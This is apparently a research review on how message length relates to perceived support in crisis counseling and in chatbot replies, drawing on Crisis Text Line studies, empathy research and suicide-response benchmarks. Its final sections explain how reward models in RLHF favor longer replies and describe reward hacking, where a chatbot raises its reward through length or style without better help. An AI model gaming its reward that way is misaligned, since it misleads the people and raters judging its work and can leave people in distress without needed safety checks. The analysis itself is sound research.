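Althoff and colleagues checked some of the obvious differences between the more and less successful counselors, and found that the two groups had similar shifts, problems and workloads. Both took the first conversation in the queue about 60 percent of the time and chose another the rest of the time. The more successful counselors' texters wrote slightly longer opening messages, which the researchers take as a sign that assignment wasn't perfectly random.

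Some counselors probably also ended up in the wrong group by chance. A counselor who helps 62 percent of texters in the long run, about the average here, could easily score 50 or 74 percent on 16 surveys. These errors would usually hide real differences between the groups, but they could also create false ones, because the success rates and message lengths came from the same conversations. A counselor who happened to get several talkative, hopeful texters might both write more and succeed more often.

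### Separating the counselor from the texter

In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) tried to solve these problems with a much larger set of Crisis Text Line data. They studied the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counselors. They asked whether the service would get better results by giving more conversations to counselors with a particular habit, such as writing longer messages.

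Their first concern was that different counselors get different texters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana writes long messages and works nights, while Ben writes short ones and works afternoons. Ana's texters rate 90 percent of conversations as helpful and Ben's rate 84 percent. If Ben had answered Ana's texters, 88 percent would have rated him as helpful. The gap then has two parts:

observed gap = (Ana with her texters − Ben with Ana's texters) + (Ben with Ana's texters − Ben with his own texters)

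6 points = (90 − 88) + (88 − 84)

Two of the six points come from the counselors and four from the texters, so anyone making a simple comparison would wrongly credit those four to Ana. Nobody can calculate this split directly, because Ben never answered Ana's texters.

In the real data, 28 percent of conversations in the morning involved suicidal thoughts, compared with 22 percent in the afternoon. Three quarters of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m. ended properly, compared with 68 percent between noon and 6 p.m. A counselor's results therefore depend partly on when they work.

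Counselors choose their shifts, but within a shift the service assigns them texters more or less at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared Ana and Ben only on shifts that both had worked. They defined a shift as the same six hours of the same weekday within a three-month period, such as Wednesdays from midnight to 6 a.m. between January and March 2017. Within such a shift, Ana's and Ben's texters should be equally easy to help on average, so the second part of the gap should be about zero.

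Their other concern was that texters influence how counselors write. Counselors say "you're welcome" when texters thank them, and those texters are often satisfied, but that doesn't mean counselors should say it more often. Similarly, a texter who explains a lot may get longer replies and also be easier to help.

To remove this influence, Zhang and colleagues measured each counselor's habits in the even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. A talkative texter might lead Ana to write longer messages in her twelfth conversation, but could hardly affect how a different texter rated her thirteenth. If counselors who write longer messages in one half get better ratings in the other, the link probably comes from the counselors.

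The researchers then combined the two corrections. They compared each pair of counselors' outcomes on shared shifts in one half of the data, and checked whether the counselor with the better outcomes had written longer messages in the other half. They summarized the results with Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares the number of pairs in which the rankings by outcome and message length agree with the number in which they disagree. A tau of 0.1 would mean that, leaving out ties, the counselor who wrote more had the better outcome in 55 percent of pairs.

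The corrections depend on some simplifications. In practice, the service answers texters with clear suicidal thoughts first, and more experienced counselors can take several conversations at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions, which could mean that counselors on the same shift still talk with somewhat different groups of texters.

### Ratings and proper endings

The study measured two outcomes. One was whether the texter rated the conversation as helpful. Texters rated 29 percent of conversations, and 87 percent of those ratings were positive. The other was closure, which means that the conversation came to a proper end and the texter didn't just stop answering. Closure occurred in 72 percent of conversations.

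The link between longer messages and better ratings held after both corrections. Zhang and colleagues conclude that giving more conversations to counselors who tend to write longer messages might improve ratings. Positive language was also linked to better ratings in a simple comparison, but that link was largely due to circumstances. The corrections were strict enough to rule out this other plausible habit, which makes the result for message length more convincing.

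Counselors whose wording was closer to the texter's also got better ratings. But Althoff and colleagues had found that more successful counselors echoed the texter less when replying to opening messages. The two studies measured similarity at different points in the conversation, so both results could be right, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about any single study of this kind.

The results for closure give little support to longer messages. Zhang and colleagues' written results don't single out message length for this outcome, but they describe a model that used it together with counselors' other habits, such as speed and tone. The model predicted which of two counselors on the same shift would bring a higher share of conversations to a proper close. It was right 50.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A similar model for ratings was right 56.6 percent of the time.

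The researchers also simulated giving all the conversations in a shift to the counselors the models ranked highest. When the top quarter took them, ratings improved in 74 percent of the 55 shifts studied. Closure didn't improve significantly. These simulations used all the habits together, so they don't show how much message length contributed.

Closure may be a poor measure of what counselors do. A texter may stop answering because their phone died or a parent walked in. Even a counselor's own record of closing conversations predicted the better of two counselors only 51.6 percent of the time. If closure hardly depends on the counselor, we shouldn't expect it to depend much on the length of the counselor's messages.

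### What a longer message can mean

Zhang and colleagues studied which counselors to assign, and their findings may not apply to how counselors should write. People who write longer messages may also be more attentive, more eloquent or better at typing. The two corrections remove differences between texters, but not these differences between counselors. If eloquence explains the better ratings, telling a less eloquent counselor to write ten more words would do little to improve them. Zhang and colleagues make this point themselves.

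The range of lengths also matters. A counselor who goes from 12 words to 16 might add "it sounds like you" to the start of a sentence, while a 200-word reply is a different kind of message, with several suggestions and perhaps no question.

We can't extrapolate in a straight line from short counseling messages to much longer ones. In Althoff and colleagues' comparison, 4 extra tokens went with a success rate 19 percentage points higher. At that rate, a counselor who wrote 200-token replies would succeed more than 900 percent of the time, which is impossible. The benefit has to level off, and it could reverse if longer messages leave the texter less room to talk. These data don't show at what length either might happen.

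*Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations* (Buda, Tripodi and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the balance between counselor and texter matters. The researchers analyzed survey answers from 404,017 Crisis Text Line conversations between 2017 and 2023. Of the texters surveyed, 86 percent agreed somewhat or strongly that the counselor was "genuinely concerned for my well-being". The researchers trained a model on 50,000 of the conversations to find which features of the counselor's language were associated with agreement.

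Counselors who wrote more words over the whole conversation got better ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in total words multiplied the odds of a positive rating by 1.17. But counselors who wrote more than the texter, turn by turn, got worse ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio of counselor to texter words multiplied the odds by 0.77. If 86 percent of ratings were positive to begin with, the first change would raise that share to about 88 percent and the second would lower it to about 83 percent.

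This fits the idea that texters like counselors who say a lot over a conversation without saying too much at once. A 200-word reply to a 24-word message has a ratio of more than eight. But the ratio also rises when texters write less. If someone has lost interest and answers "ok" or "idk", even a counselor's normal message will be many times as long. Some of the lower ratings may come from texters who were already unhappy with the conversation.

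Buda and colleagues neither compared counselors on the same shift nor measured habits and ratings in separate conversations. The strongest positive link they found was with the counselor's positive tone, which was not a reliable way to choose counselors in Zhang and colleagues' study. The links with word count could have the same problem. They are useful mainly because they suggest that total words and words per turn can have opposite effects, which a study of average message length could miss.

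### Whether texters' ratings are a fair test

Texters, too, may be biased by message length. This is a particular problem with Buda and colleagues' question, because texters may take a longer message as a sign of concern even if it is no more useful. The bias could also affect whether they call a conversation helpful.

Length bias is less of a problem for Althoff and colleagues, who asked texters how they were feeling, because a texter could be impressed by long messages and still feel no better. The more successful counselors in that study also wrote more, so length bias probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But Althoff and colleagues didn't make the corrections that Zhang and colleagues did, so their comparison is weaker.

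Given the response rate in Zhang and colleagues' data, about 71 percent of conversations got no survey rating from the texter, 25 percent got a positive one and 4 percent got a negative one. If unhappy texters were more likely to skip the survey after talking to a wordy counselor, wordy counselors would look better than they were. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how often counselors were rated and how good their ratings were. This is reassuring about comparisons between counselors, but it doesn't show how texters who skipped the survey felt.

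There is little other research to settle the question. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of services that people at risk of suicide can easily reach, found seven studies on the effects of text-based crisis support, all from Canada, the United States or the Netherlands. One of the seven was about a peer support forum rather than counselors.

### What the counselor says at difficult moments

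Averaging message length gives every turn equal weight, but some turns probably matter much more than others. In *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025) looked for the moments in Crisis Text Line conversations when the counselor's next reply could most affect whether the texter stayed.

At each point, one language model wrote ten replies that a counselor might plausibly send. Another model then estimated the chance that the texter would abandon the conversation after each reply. The researchers measured how much those chances varied:

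pivotal score = variance of P(texter leaves, given the conversation so far and a possible reply)

If all ten replies led to a 40 percent chance of leaving, the variance would be zero and the choice of reply would hardly matter. If five led to a 20 percent chance and five to a 60 percent chance, the variance would be 0.04, and the texter's chance of leaving would depend on the reply. Variance was often high after messages in which texters asked what to do, were unsure how to go on or disclosed something significant.

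The researchers applied this measure to 1,000 conversations. Texters had abandoned half of them, and had finished the other half and rated them as helpful. The researchers compared the most pivotal tenth of moments with the least pivotal tenth. Counselors took an average of 102 seconds to reply at the most pivotal moments and 95 seconds at the least pivotal, but the length of their replies didn't differ significantly. Counselors seem to have spent the extra time choosing what to say.

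In successful conversations, counselors' replies at these moments were more likely to reduce the predicted chance that the texter would leave. The study didn't test whether longer replies did this better than shorter ones. It also doesn't show that the replies caused the outcomes, since a texter determined to leave might have made any reply look ineffective. The forecasts were right only 73 percent of the time.

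In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) studied how counselors improve by comparing each counselor's first 50 conversations with their latest 50, among counselors who had taken at least 125. A language model scored how well each conversation ended, from 1 to 5. Scores rose on average, but 36 percent of counselors didn't improve.

The researchers then tried to predict which counselors would improve. They identified "downturns", the moments in unsuccessful conversations when the predicted chance of the texter leaving rose most after the counselor's reply, and checked how the counselor handled similar moments in later conversations. Using changes within the first 50 conversations, their system distinguished future improvers from non-improvers 61.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model based on the counselors' messages, but not on such changes,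 was right 57 to 58 percent of the time.

In one example, a texter said they had wanted to die for a week and didn't know what to do. The counselor praised the texter's openness and asked for their first name. Later, in a similar conversation, the same counselor offered support and asked what had happened recently to make the texter feel this way. The two replies are about the same length (17 and 15 words in the paper's paraphrases), but the later one is more useful because it asks a better question.

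The researchers didn't measure the effect of message length, and one example can't show that length is unimportant. But a counselor can write a better reply without writing a longer one, and an average word count wouldn't reflect the improvement.

### Replies as long as a chatbot's

The counselors in these studies usually wrote far less than a chatbot does, so research on longer replies has to come from other settings. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied university students who used a chatbot for programming help. They found 1,718 cases in which a student was still confused after an earlier answer, and looked at how the student responded to the next answer. The chatbot's replies in these cases averaged 442 words.

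For each extra 100 words in a reply, the odds that the student showed understanding in the next message were 20 percent lower (odds ratio 0.80, 95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89), and the odds that the student was still confused were 10 percent higher. Students showed understanding after 16.2 percent of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1 percent of the longest quarter. Encouraging or sympathetic language made no detectable difference, but the odds of understanding were about twice as high after replies with an example or analogy.

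A confused student and a person in crisis may both struggle to pick out the important part of a long message. But the chatbot may have written longer replies to harder questions, and those questions would have left more students confused whatever the length of the reply. Understanding was also hard to measure. The researchers assumed that students had understood if they moved on to a new topic without showing further confusion, but some of those students may have given up. Programming students aren't necessarily distressed, so the study is only weak evidence of what might happen on a crisis line.

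A better test would randomly assign distressed people to a chatbot that writes short messages or one that writes long ones. Both could follow the same rules about asking about danger and giving advice, and researchers could measure distress before and after. Existing trials show that much of this is practical. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 participants finished. Some versions differed only in the written instructions that set the chatbot's personality, so researchers could use similar instructions to set message length. That trial varied whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, but not reply length, and it didn't specifically recruit people in distress.

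*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial with people who were distressed, though not necessarily in crisis. A single session with a chatbot called *overit* reduced their distress after seven days more than completing questionnaires alone did. The most common suggestions from participants, who had read the chatbot's messages while upset, included shorter replies and fewer questions per turn. Some also wanted changes to its pace and tone. Everyone who used the chatbot had the same version, so we don't know whether shorter replies would have helped them more.

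## Whether rating a single reply measures support

Texters who fill in a survey judge a whole conversation they took part in, while most rating studies ask someone else to judge one reply. Either difference could change whether the counselor or the chatbot rates higher.

### A small part of the conversation

If the turns are evenly split, a counselor writes about 360 words in an average Crisis Text Line conversation, so a study of one typical 29-word message would cover only about 8 percent of what the counselor writes. A 200-word chatbot reply, by contrast, is usually meant to be complete.

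An outside rater who saw only the question "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" might find it cold. But if a texter has just written that he can't see the point anymore, and the counselor has spent several messages listening, the same question shows that the counselor heard him and isn't afraid of the answer. This is an argument rather than a research finding. To test it, researchers would have to show raters the question with and without the earlier messages and compare the scores.

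*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar moment in a therapy session. Mark, the client, says that he feels totally lost and can't find himself. The therapist replies, "Totally lost, like, 'Where did Mark go?'", and Mark answers sadly and thoughtfully that he can't find himself. Out of context, the therapist's reply could sound like mockery.

Psychotherapists call such a response an empathic reflection, because it is meant to show the client that the therapist understands. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 43 groups of clients, found virtually no relation between the presence of these reflections and their measured effects during the session, after it or at the end of treatment. Yet clients of more empathic therapists tend to have better outcomes. *Therapist empathy and client outcome*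 (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of 0.28 across 82 groups of clients.

The 2023 review suggests that a reflection helps when the therapist offers it at the right moment and adjusts it after the client confirms or corrects it. If so, raters who see only the reflection miss much of what makes it helpful. But the studies in the review recorded whether therapists used reflections, not how good each one was, so a rating of one reflection's quality might still predict whether it helps. Many of the studies were also about treatment for substance misuse.

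### Judging the last reply or all of them

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots, shows how much scores can depend on which turns count. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also edited a list of about ten criteria, most of which a language model had drafted. Twenty-five language models supplied the replies, and a panel of three language models judged which criteria the last reply met. More than half the conversations had several turns, nearly always three from the user.

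When the researchers counted criteria met in any reply, not just the last, another 13.5 percent of the criteria were met. They also examined 200 conversations in which a model had recognized the crisis but missed at least one recommended resource or safety step. In 21 percent of the multi-turn cases, the model had earlier offered a way to reach human help but left it out of the last reply.

Judging more turns doesn't automatically give a better measure. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label the conversations turn by turn, but had to abandon the attempt because the clinicians barely agreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.03. The clinicians agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.64, when they checked the last reply against specific criteria.

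### Ratings from people in the conversation

In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) studied 155 live text conversations, 96 between a person and a chatbot and 59 between two people. Participants read a news article and wrote about it before discussing it. The researchers used chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and told them to act like a highly empathetic person. Nobody expressly told participants that they were talking to a chatbot, but the chatbot's messages began with "Bot:".

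Participants then rated their partner's "genuine empathy" on a scale from 1 to 7. Humans averaged 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. Humans also scored higher on six more detailed questions, rated from 0 to 4. The gap was largest for sharing the participant's emotions (2.37 against 1.62) and smallest for understanding their point of view (2.66 against 2.33). Participants felt about equally close to both kinds of partner.

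This is the opposite of the usual result in blind ratings of single replies, and length may be part of the reason. The researchers told the chatbots to write one sentence, or two at most, and not to be verbose. They don't report word counts, so we can't tell how well the chatbots complied or whether the human partners wrote more. If the chatbots complied, they lacked their usual advantage in length.

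The label is at least as plausible an explanation. Someone who sees "Bot:" before every message has good reason to doubt that its author has genuine empathy or shares their emotions, however well it writes. When GPT-4o rated the conversations without being told who was a chatbot, it also gave humans the higher score, 4.98 against 4.10. This suggests the label may not explain the whole gap, but GPT-4o's ratings correlated only 0.07 with the participants' own, so they are weak evidence of what the participants noticed.

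Liu and colleagues also report that people rated conversations with chatbots as better overall. They adjusted their estimates for how empathic or close the partner seemed, and they give no unadjusted averages in the main text. The result therefore means that people preferred a chatbot to a human who seemed equally empathic, which is different from preferring chatbots outright. None of these conversations was about a crisis, and a chatbot that discusses the news well may not do well in other kinds of conversation.

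Newer experiments come closer to emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience, good or bad, and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other and told them which. Each person texted for five minutes with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant. The main analysis covered the 944 people who shared an experience.

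Participants who had chosen the AI rated its empathy 0.72 points higher than similar participants who got a human instead rated the human's. Those who had chosen a human but got the AI did not rate its empathy significantly higher than other participants rated that of humans, although they were about half a point more satisfied with the conversation. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not participants had wanted to talk to an AI. Participants' preferences seem to have affected their ratings more than the AI's wording did.

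People who contact a crisis line have usually chosen to talk to a human, so the participants who chose a human are the more relevant group here. The AI had no clear advantage in empathy for this group. But the human listeners were other participants with no particular training, and a crisis counselor might have done better or worse.

Recipients sometimes agree with outside raters. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which recipients also rated AI support higher, mostly without knowing where it came from. The two groups disagree mainly when recipients know their partner is a machine.

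### What suicide experts look for

Experts in suicide prevention look for more than warmth. One long-standing test of their judgment is the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, now in its second version (SIRI-2). It contains 24 remarks by an imagined patient, each with two possible clinician responses. In one, the patient says that nobody cares whether they are alive or dead. One response is "It sounds like you're feeling pretty isolated," and the other asks why the patient thinks no one cares anymore.

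The person taking the test rates each of the 48 responses from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance between those ratings and the average ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better. The lowest possible score is 12.9. A score of 48 means the person's ratings differed from the experts' average ratings by one point on average.

In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave the test to three language models in mid-2024 and compared their scores with those of people in earlier studies. The table shows some of these scores.

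| Who took the test | SIRI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| American counselors with a master's degree, after suicide training | 41.0 |
| American doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced volunteers on a Belgian suicide crisis line | 47.5 |
| American school staff, before training | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| American counselors with a master's degree, before training | 54.7 |
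| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

The models ranked the responses in much the same order as the experts, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.96. Their main mistake was to rate the responses too highly. ChatGPT rated 40 of the 48 responses higher than the experts did, and its ratings were 0.865 points higher on average across all 48. That adds up to about 42 points, which accounts for most of its score of 45.7. Claude's ratings were too high by 0.61 points on average and Gemini's by 0.73.

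The models in this study only judged replies, and newer models may judge better. The human scores are more useful for interpreting compassion ratings. Experienced crisis volunteers differed from the experts by about a point per response, and suicide training brought counselors' ratings closer to the experts'. Untrained outside raters may therefore miss problems experts would see, although none of the groups in the table was a sample of the general public.

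The test also weakens the argument about single turns. Its responses are short and each follows a single remark, yet experts agreed about them enough to set a standard. An expert can tell whether a short reply taken from a longer conversation is good or bad.

Experts also disagree, sometimes widely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide. In 27.5 percent of the 229 disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "Best Practice" and the other chose "High Potential for Harm", which was the most common split. So replacing outside raters with a few clinicians would not settle every comparison.

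Clinical reviews have found problems that a compassion rating could miss. Psychologists working with Shimgekar and colleagues examined AI replies to 200 posts about suicide. When a post mentioned a previous attempt or a method, the replies didn't always move from supportive listening to immediate intervention. In DistressBench, the median model met 85 percent of the criteria for compassion but only 46 percent of those for de-escalation.

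### How the criteria decide the winner

If raters scored the two replies to the man who lost his job, which one scored higher would depend on the rating questions. The scoring system in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), for example, rewards three behaviors and penalizes three others, including unsolicited advice, which many rating studies don't penalize.

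The researchers used it in an experiment called Lend an Ear. In 2,904 conversations, 968 participants tried to support a language model that played someone with a personal or work problem. The conversations lasted about four minutes and averaged 11 turns. Another language model then scored each participant's side of the conversation from 1 to 5 on all six behaviors. The total is the sum of the scores for the three good behaviors minus the sum for the three bad ones, so it can range from −12 to 12.

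The table applies these criteria to the two replies. The scores are invented for illustration, and other judges might choose different ones.

| Behavior | 25-word reply | 200-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the person to say more | 3 | 1 |
| Validates emotions | 3 | 5 |
| Demonstrates understanding | 4 | 3 |
| Gives unsolicited advice (penalized) | 1 | 5 |
| Shifts attention to the writer (penalized) | 1 | 1 |
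| Dismisses emotions (penalized) | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 1 |

The short reply scores six points higher, entirely because it asks a question and gives no advice. Without the rows for those two items, the first and fourth, both replies score 5. If we count only validation, the long reply scores two points higher. Bergner and colleagues' questions about coping would favor the long reply further.

The criteria in *Lend an Ear* suit crisis counseling better than a question about compassion does, but they leave out the question about suicide. Experts wrote a protocol for *Between Help and Harm* (2025) that includes it. Under this protocol, a strong reply shows compassion, checks for immediate danger, gives local crisis lines and asks about a crisis plan. The short reply would do better at checking for immediate danger. The long one mentions a crisis line but gives no number, and neither asks about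 a plan.

Criteria written by clinicians can also favor length. A counselor could cover the points in the expert protocol over ten messages, but a single reply needs many words to cover them all. A well-timed 25-word question would fail most of the criteria. Rein and colleagues found that longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher on DistressBench, with a correlation of 0.43. The top-scoring model wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the models as a group, and adjusting for length moved it from first to seventh. Some of those words would have been useful, since a safety plan takes space.

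Even a small ambiguity in a criterion can favor longer replies. The clinicians who checked DistressBench agreed least about whether a reply had recognized the crisis, because the criteria didn't specify whether it had to name the distress or could show recognition indirectly. A reply that states everything explicitly passes under either reading, and it will usually be longer.

Kumar and colleagues found that people can score higher without writing more. Participants who got feedback from an AI coach after their first conversation raised their total score by about one standard deviation more than the group without feedback. They validated more, asked more questions and gave less advice. Their conversations still averaged roughly 200 words and 11 or 12 turns.

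Humans would not necessarily outscore chatbots under these criteria, however. When the researchers had language models play the supporter, the conversations scored high but varied much less than those people produced. A chatbot that answers a Reddit post with a long list of advice may ask questions when someone is there to answer them.

### In defense of the rating studies

One reply to these criticisms is that outside raters agree with more careful measures more than we might expect. Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of whole conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. When the conversations' scores on such a measure differed by one point, participants chose the higher-scoring one 51 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They chose it 73 percent of the time when the gap was five points and 93 percent when it was ten. Untrained raters can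 evidently value questions and restraint when they see a whole conversation.

That result compares outside raters with a language model, not with recipients, because no human received the support. The people giving the support were poor judges of it. After their conversations, 87 percent thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the language model rated only 9 percent that highly. Their ratings were almost unrelated to the model's.

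A 2011 review of psychotherapy research by Elliott and colleagues found that clients' ratings of a therapist's empathy had an average correlation of 0.32 with treatment outcomes, compared with 0.25 for observers' ratings and 0.20 for therapists' ratings of themselves. The difference between clients and observers could easily be due to chance. These correlations mean that clients' ratings account for about 10 percent of the variation in outcomes and observers' ratings for about 6 percent.

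Observers' ratings of therapists' empathy were related to how clients did, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on outside raters. But clients and observers agreed only moderately, so they may have picked up on different things. The observers had also typically been trained and had listened to two to five minutes of a recorded session, which is much more context than a single reply. Clients who are getting better may think more kindly of their therapist, which would inflate the correlation between clients' ratings and their outcomes without showing that empathy helped.

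Defenders can also point out that blind ratings avoid the prejudice against chatbots that Rubin and colleagues found. The chatbots' lead also does not seem to come from a lack of effort by the human writers, since Shi and colleagues cite research in which paying people to write better replies did not narrow the gap.

These are good reasons to use blind ratings to compare writing, but weaker reasons to use them to predict how a person in crisis would react, since that person would normally know whether they were talking to a human. Prejudice against chatbots may be unfair, but it still affects how the support feels.

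The last argument for rating studies is that feeling cared for matters in itself. Someone who feels dismissed may stop writing before a counselor can ask anything. Feeling supported can also affect whom people turn to next. In Shi and colleagues' study, 70 percent of participants who had talked to an AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for a future emotional conversation, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a human. If chatbots make people feel cared for, that is a benefit, even when their replies would fail an expert's checklist.

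In a crisis, feeling understood can't replace a check for danger. A man who has just taken an overdose might feel deeply understood by a reply that never asks what he has done. A compassion rating measures only one part of the support he needs, so it should not be used to score the support as a whole.

### Real crisis transcripts

No published study appears to have had outside raters compare real crisis transcripts with chatbot replies, although a wider search might find one. The Toronto experiments used crisis responders but gave them invented accounts. DistressBench used invented users and measured chatbots against criteria, without comparing them to replies from a live crisis conversation.

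Crisis Text Line has let researchers analyze its conversations, so suitable transcripts exist, but showing them to hundreds of paid raters would raise serious questions about privacy and consent. Researchers could instead show a small group of vetted raters each transcript up to the same point, with the counselor's next message and a chatbot's side by side. The raters would then have the context that most studies leave out. They still couldn't see how the texter would have answered the chatbot, because the texter received only the counselor's message.

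## Length in automated judging and in training

Developers use comparisons of single replies to train chatbots, and language models now make many of these comparisons in place of people. A preference for length can therefore affect how a chatbot writes as well as how it scores. This could matter to many people in distress. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people a week who express suicidal intent or plans in conversations with ChatGPT.

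### From raters' choices to longer replies

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each reply a number, so that chosen replies tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The standard formula is:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

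If A's reward is one point higher, a rater should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. In the last step, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Even a slight preference for length can have a large effect in this last step. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal replies 56 percent of the time. By the formula, the longer reply's reward is about 0.24 points higher. Training pushes the chatbot toward the higher reward every time, so unless the penalty prevents it, the chatbot could end up nearly always writing the longer reply, even though raters would choose the shorter one 44 percent of the time.

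A chatbot replying to the man who lost his job might raise its reward by adding a sentence about sleep or a daily walk. If it asked him about suicide, it would get no reward for what he might reveal in his answer, because the raters only compared single replies.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of this training's effect is to make answers longer. They trained a small language model, Llama-7B, on three sets of comparisons: people's choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and conversations in which a language model had written one deliberately better reply and one deliberately worse reply.

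The researchers sorted replies from before and after training into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They then repeated the training, replacing the reward model with a rule that scored a reply only by how close it came to a target length, set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. They used OpenAI's language models to measure how often each trained version beat the untrained one.

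| Training data | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training | Share of reward gain within groups of similar length | Wins with reward model | Wins with length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length rule worked about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. The 2 percent for general questions is less certain than it looks, because replies from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. When the researchers used a stronger penalty against drifting, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15 percent, which is still low.

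Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may themselves have favored long replies, but that doesn't fully explain the length rule's success. On general questions, the model trained with the rule averaged only 118 tokens and won almost as often as the one trained with the reward model, which averaged 230. When the researchers had the untrained model write eight replies and picked the longest, the chosen replies averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 percent of the time. They suggest that the penalty against drifting discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Some of the extra words were therefore probably useful, even though the rule rewarded them regardless of content.

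The reward models also favored length more consistently than the original comparisons did. The longer reply had won in 56 to 63 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset, but when the reward models scored several replies to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models gave the two replies in most pairs nearly equal scores. In most of the pairs with a clear difference in score, the longer reply had won, and when the models scored the losing reply clearly higher, it was usually the longer one. A chatbot trained with these reward models could become wordier than the raters wanted.

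### Newer reward models

Developers have tried to fix this since 2023, with mixed results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, where an answer can be much longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 171 words on average and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the short and padded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

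None of the five did. An older model favored padded correct answers, but it did no better than chance when the answers had their normal lengths. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

*PIKA* (2025) reports a milder preference for length. A reward model scored five replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest reply won 30.8 percent of the time, and length and reward correlated at 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor. That seems right, although the longest reply would have won only 20 percent of the time by chance. The replies also averaged around 5,000 characters, so we can't infer much from this result about how a 25-word reply would do against one of 200 words.

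Neither study tested supportive replies, and commercial chatbots may have been trained with quite different reward models, so we can't tell whether current reward models would favor long or short replies to a person in crisis. The chatbots still write long replies, as DistressBench shows.

Fein and colleagues also found a bias against hedging, which could affect crisis replies of any length. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure," the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Successful counselors often hedge, which lets the texter correct them. A chatbot trained to avoid hedging might state its guesses about someone's life as facts. The test used factual questions, though, and reward models may score hedges about feelings differently.

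### Removing length from a benchmark score

Length bias can also distort benchmarks that use automated judges. AlpacaEval gives a chatbot 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each reply with one from a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. The chatbot's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its reply. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily change this score by prompting for shorter or longer replies. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own ordinary replies from 50 to 22.9 percent, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3 percent.

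They corrected the score with a regression. It predicts the log-odds of a win, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

log-odds of a win = model + length + instruction

length = *φ* × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The model term represents the general quality of the chatbot's replies, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The researchers estimate *φ*, the strength of the length effect, separately for each chatbot. Because tanh levels off, another 100 words matter less when a reply is already much longer than the baseline's.

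After fitting the equation, they set the difference in length to zero, which removes the length term, and convert the other two terms back into a win rate. This win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the chatbot if its replies were exactly as long as the baseline's.

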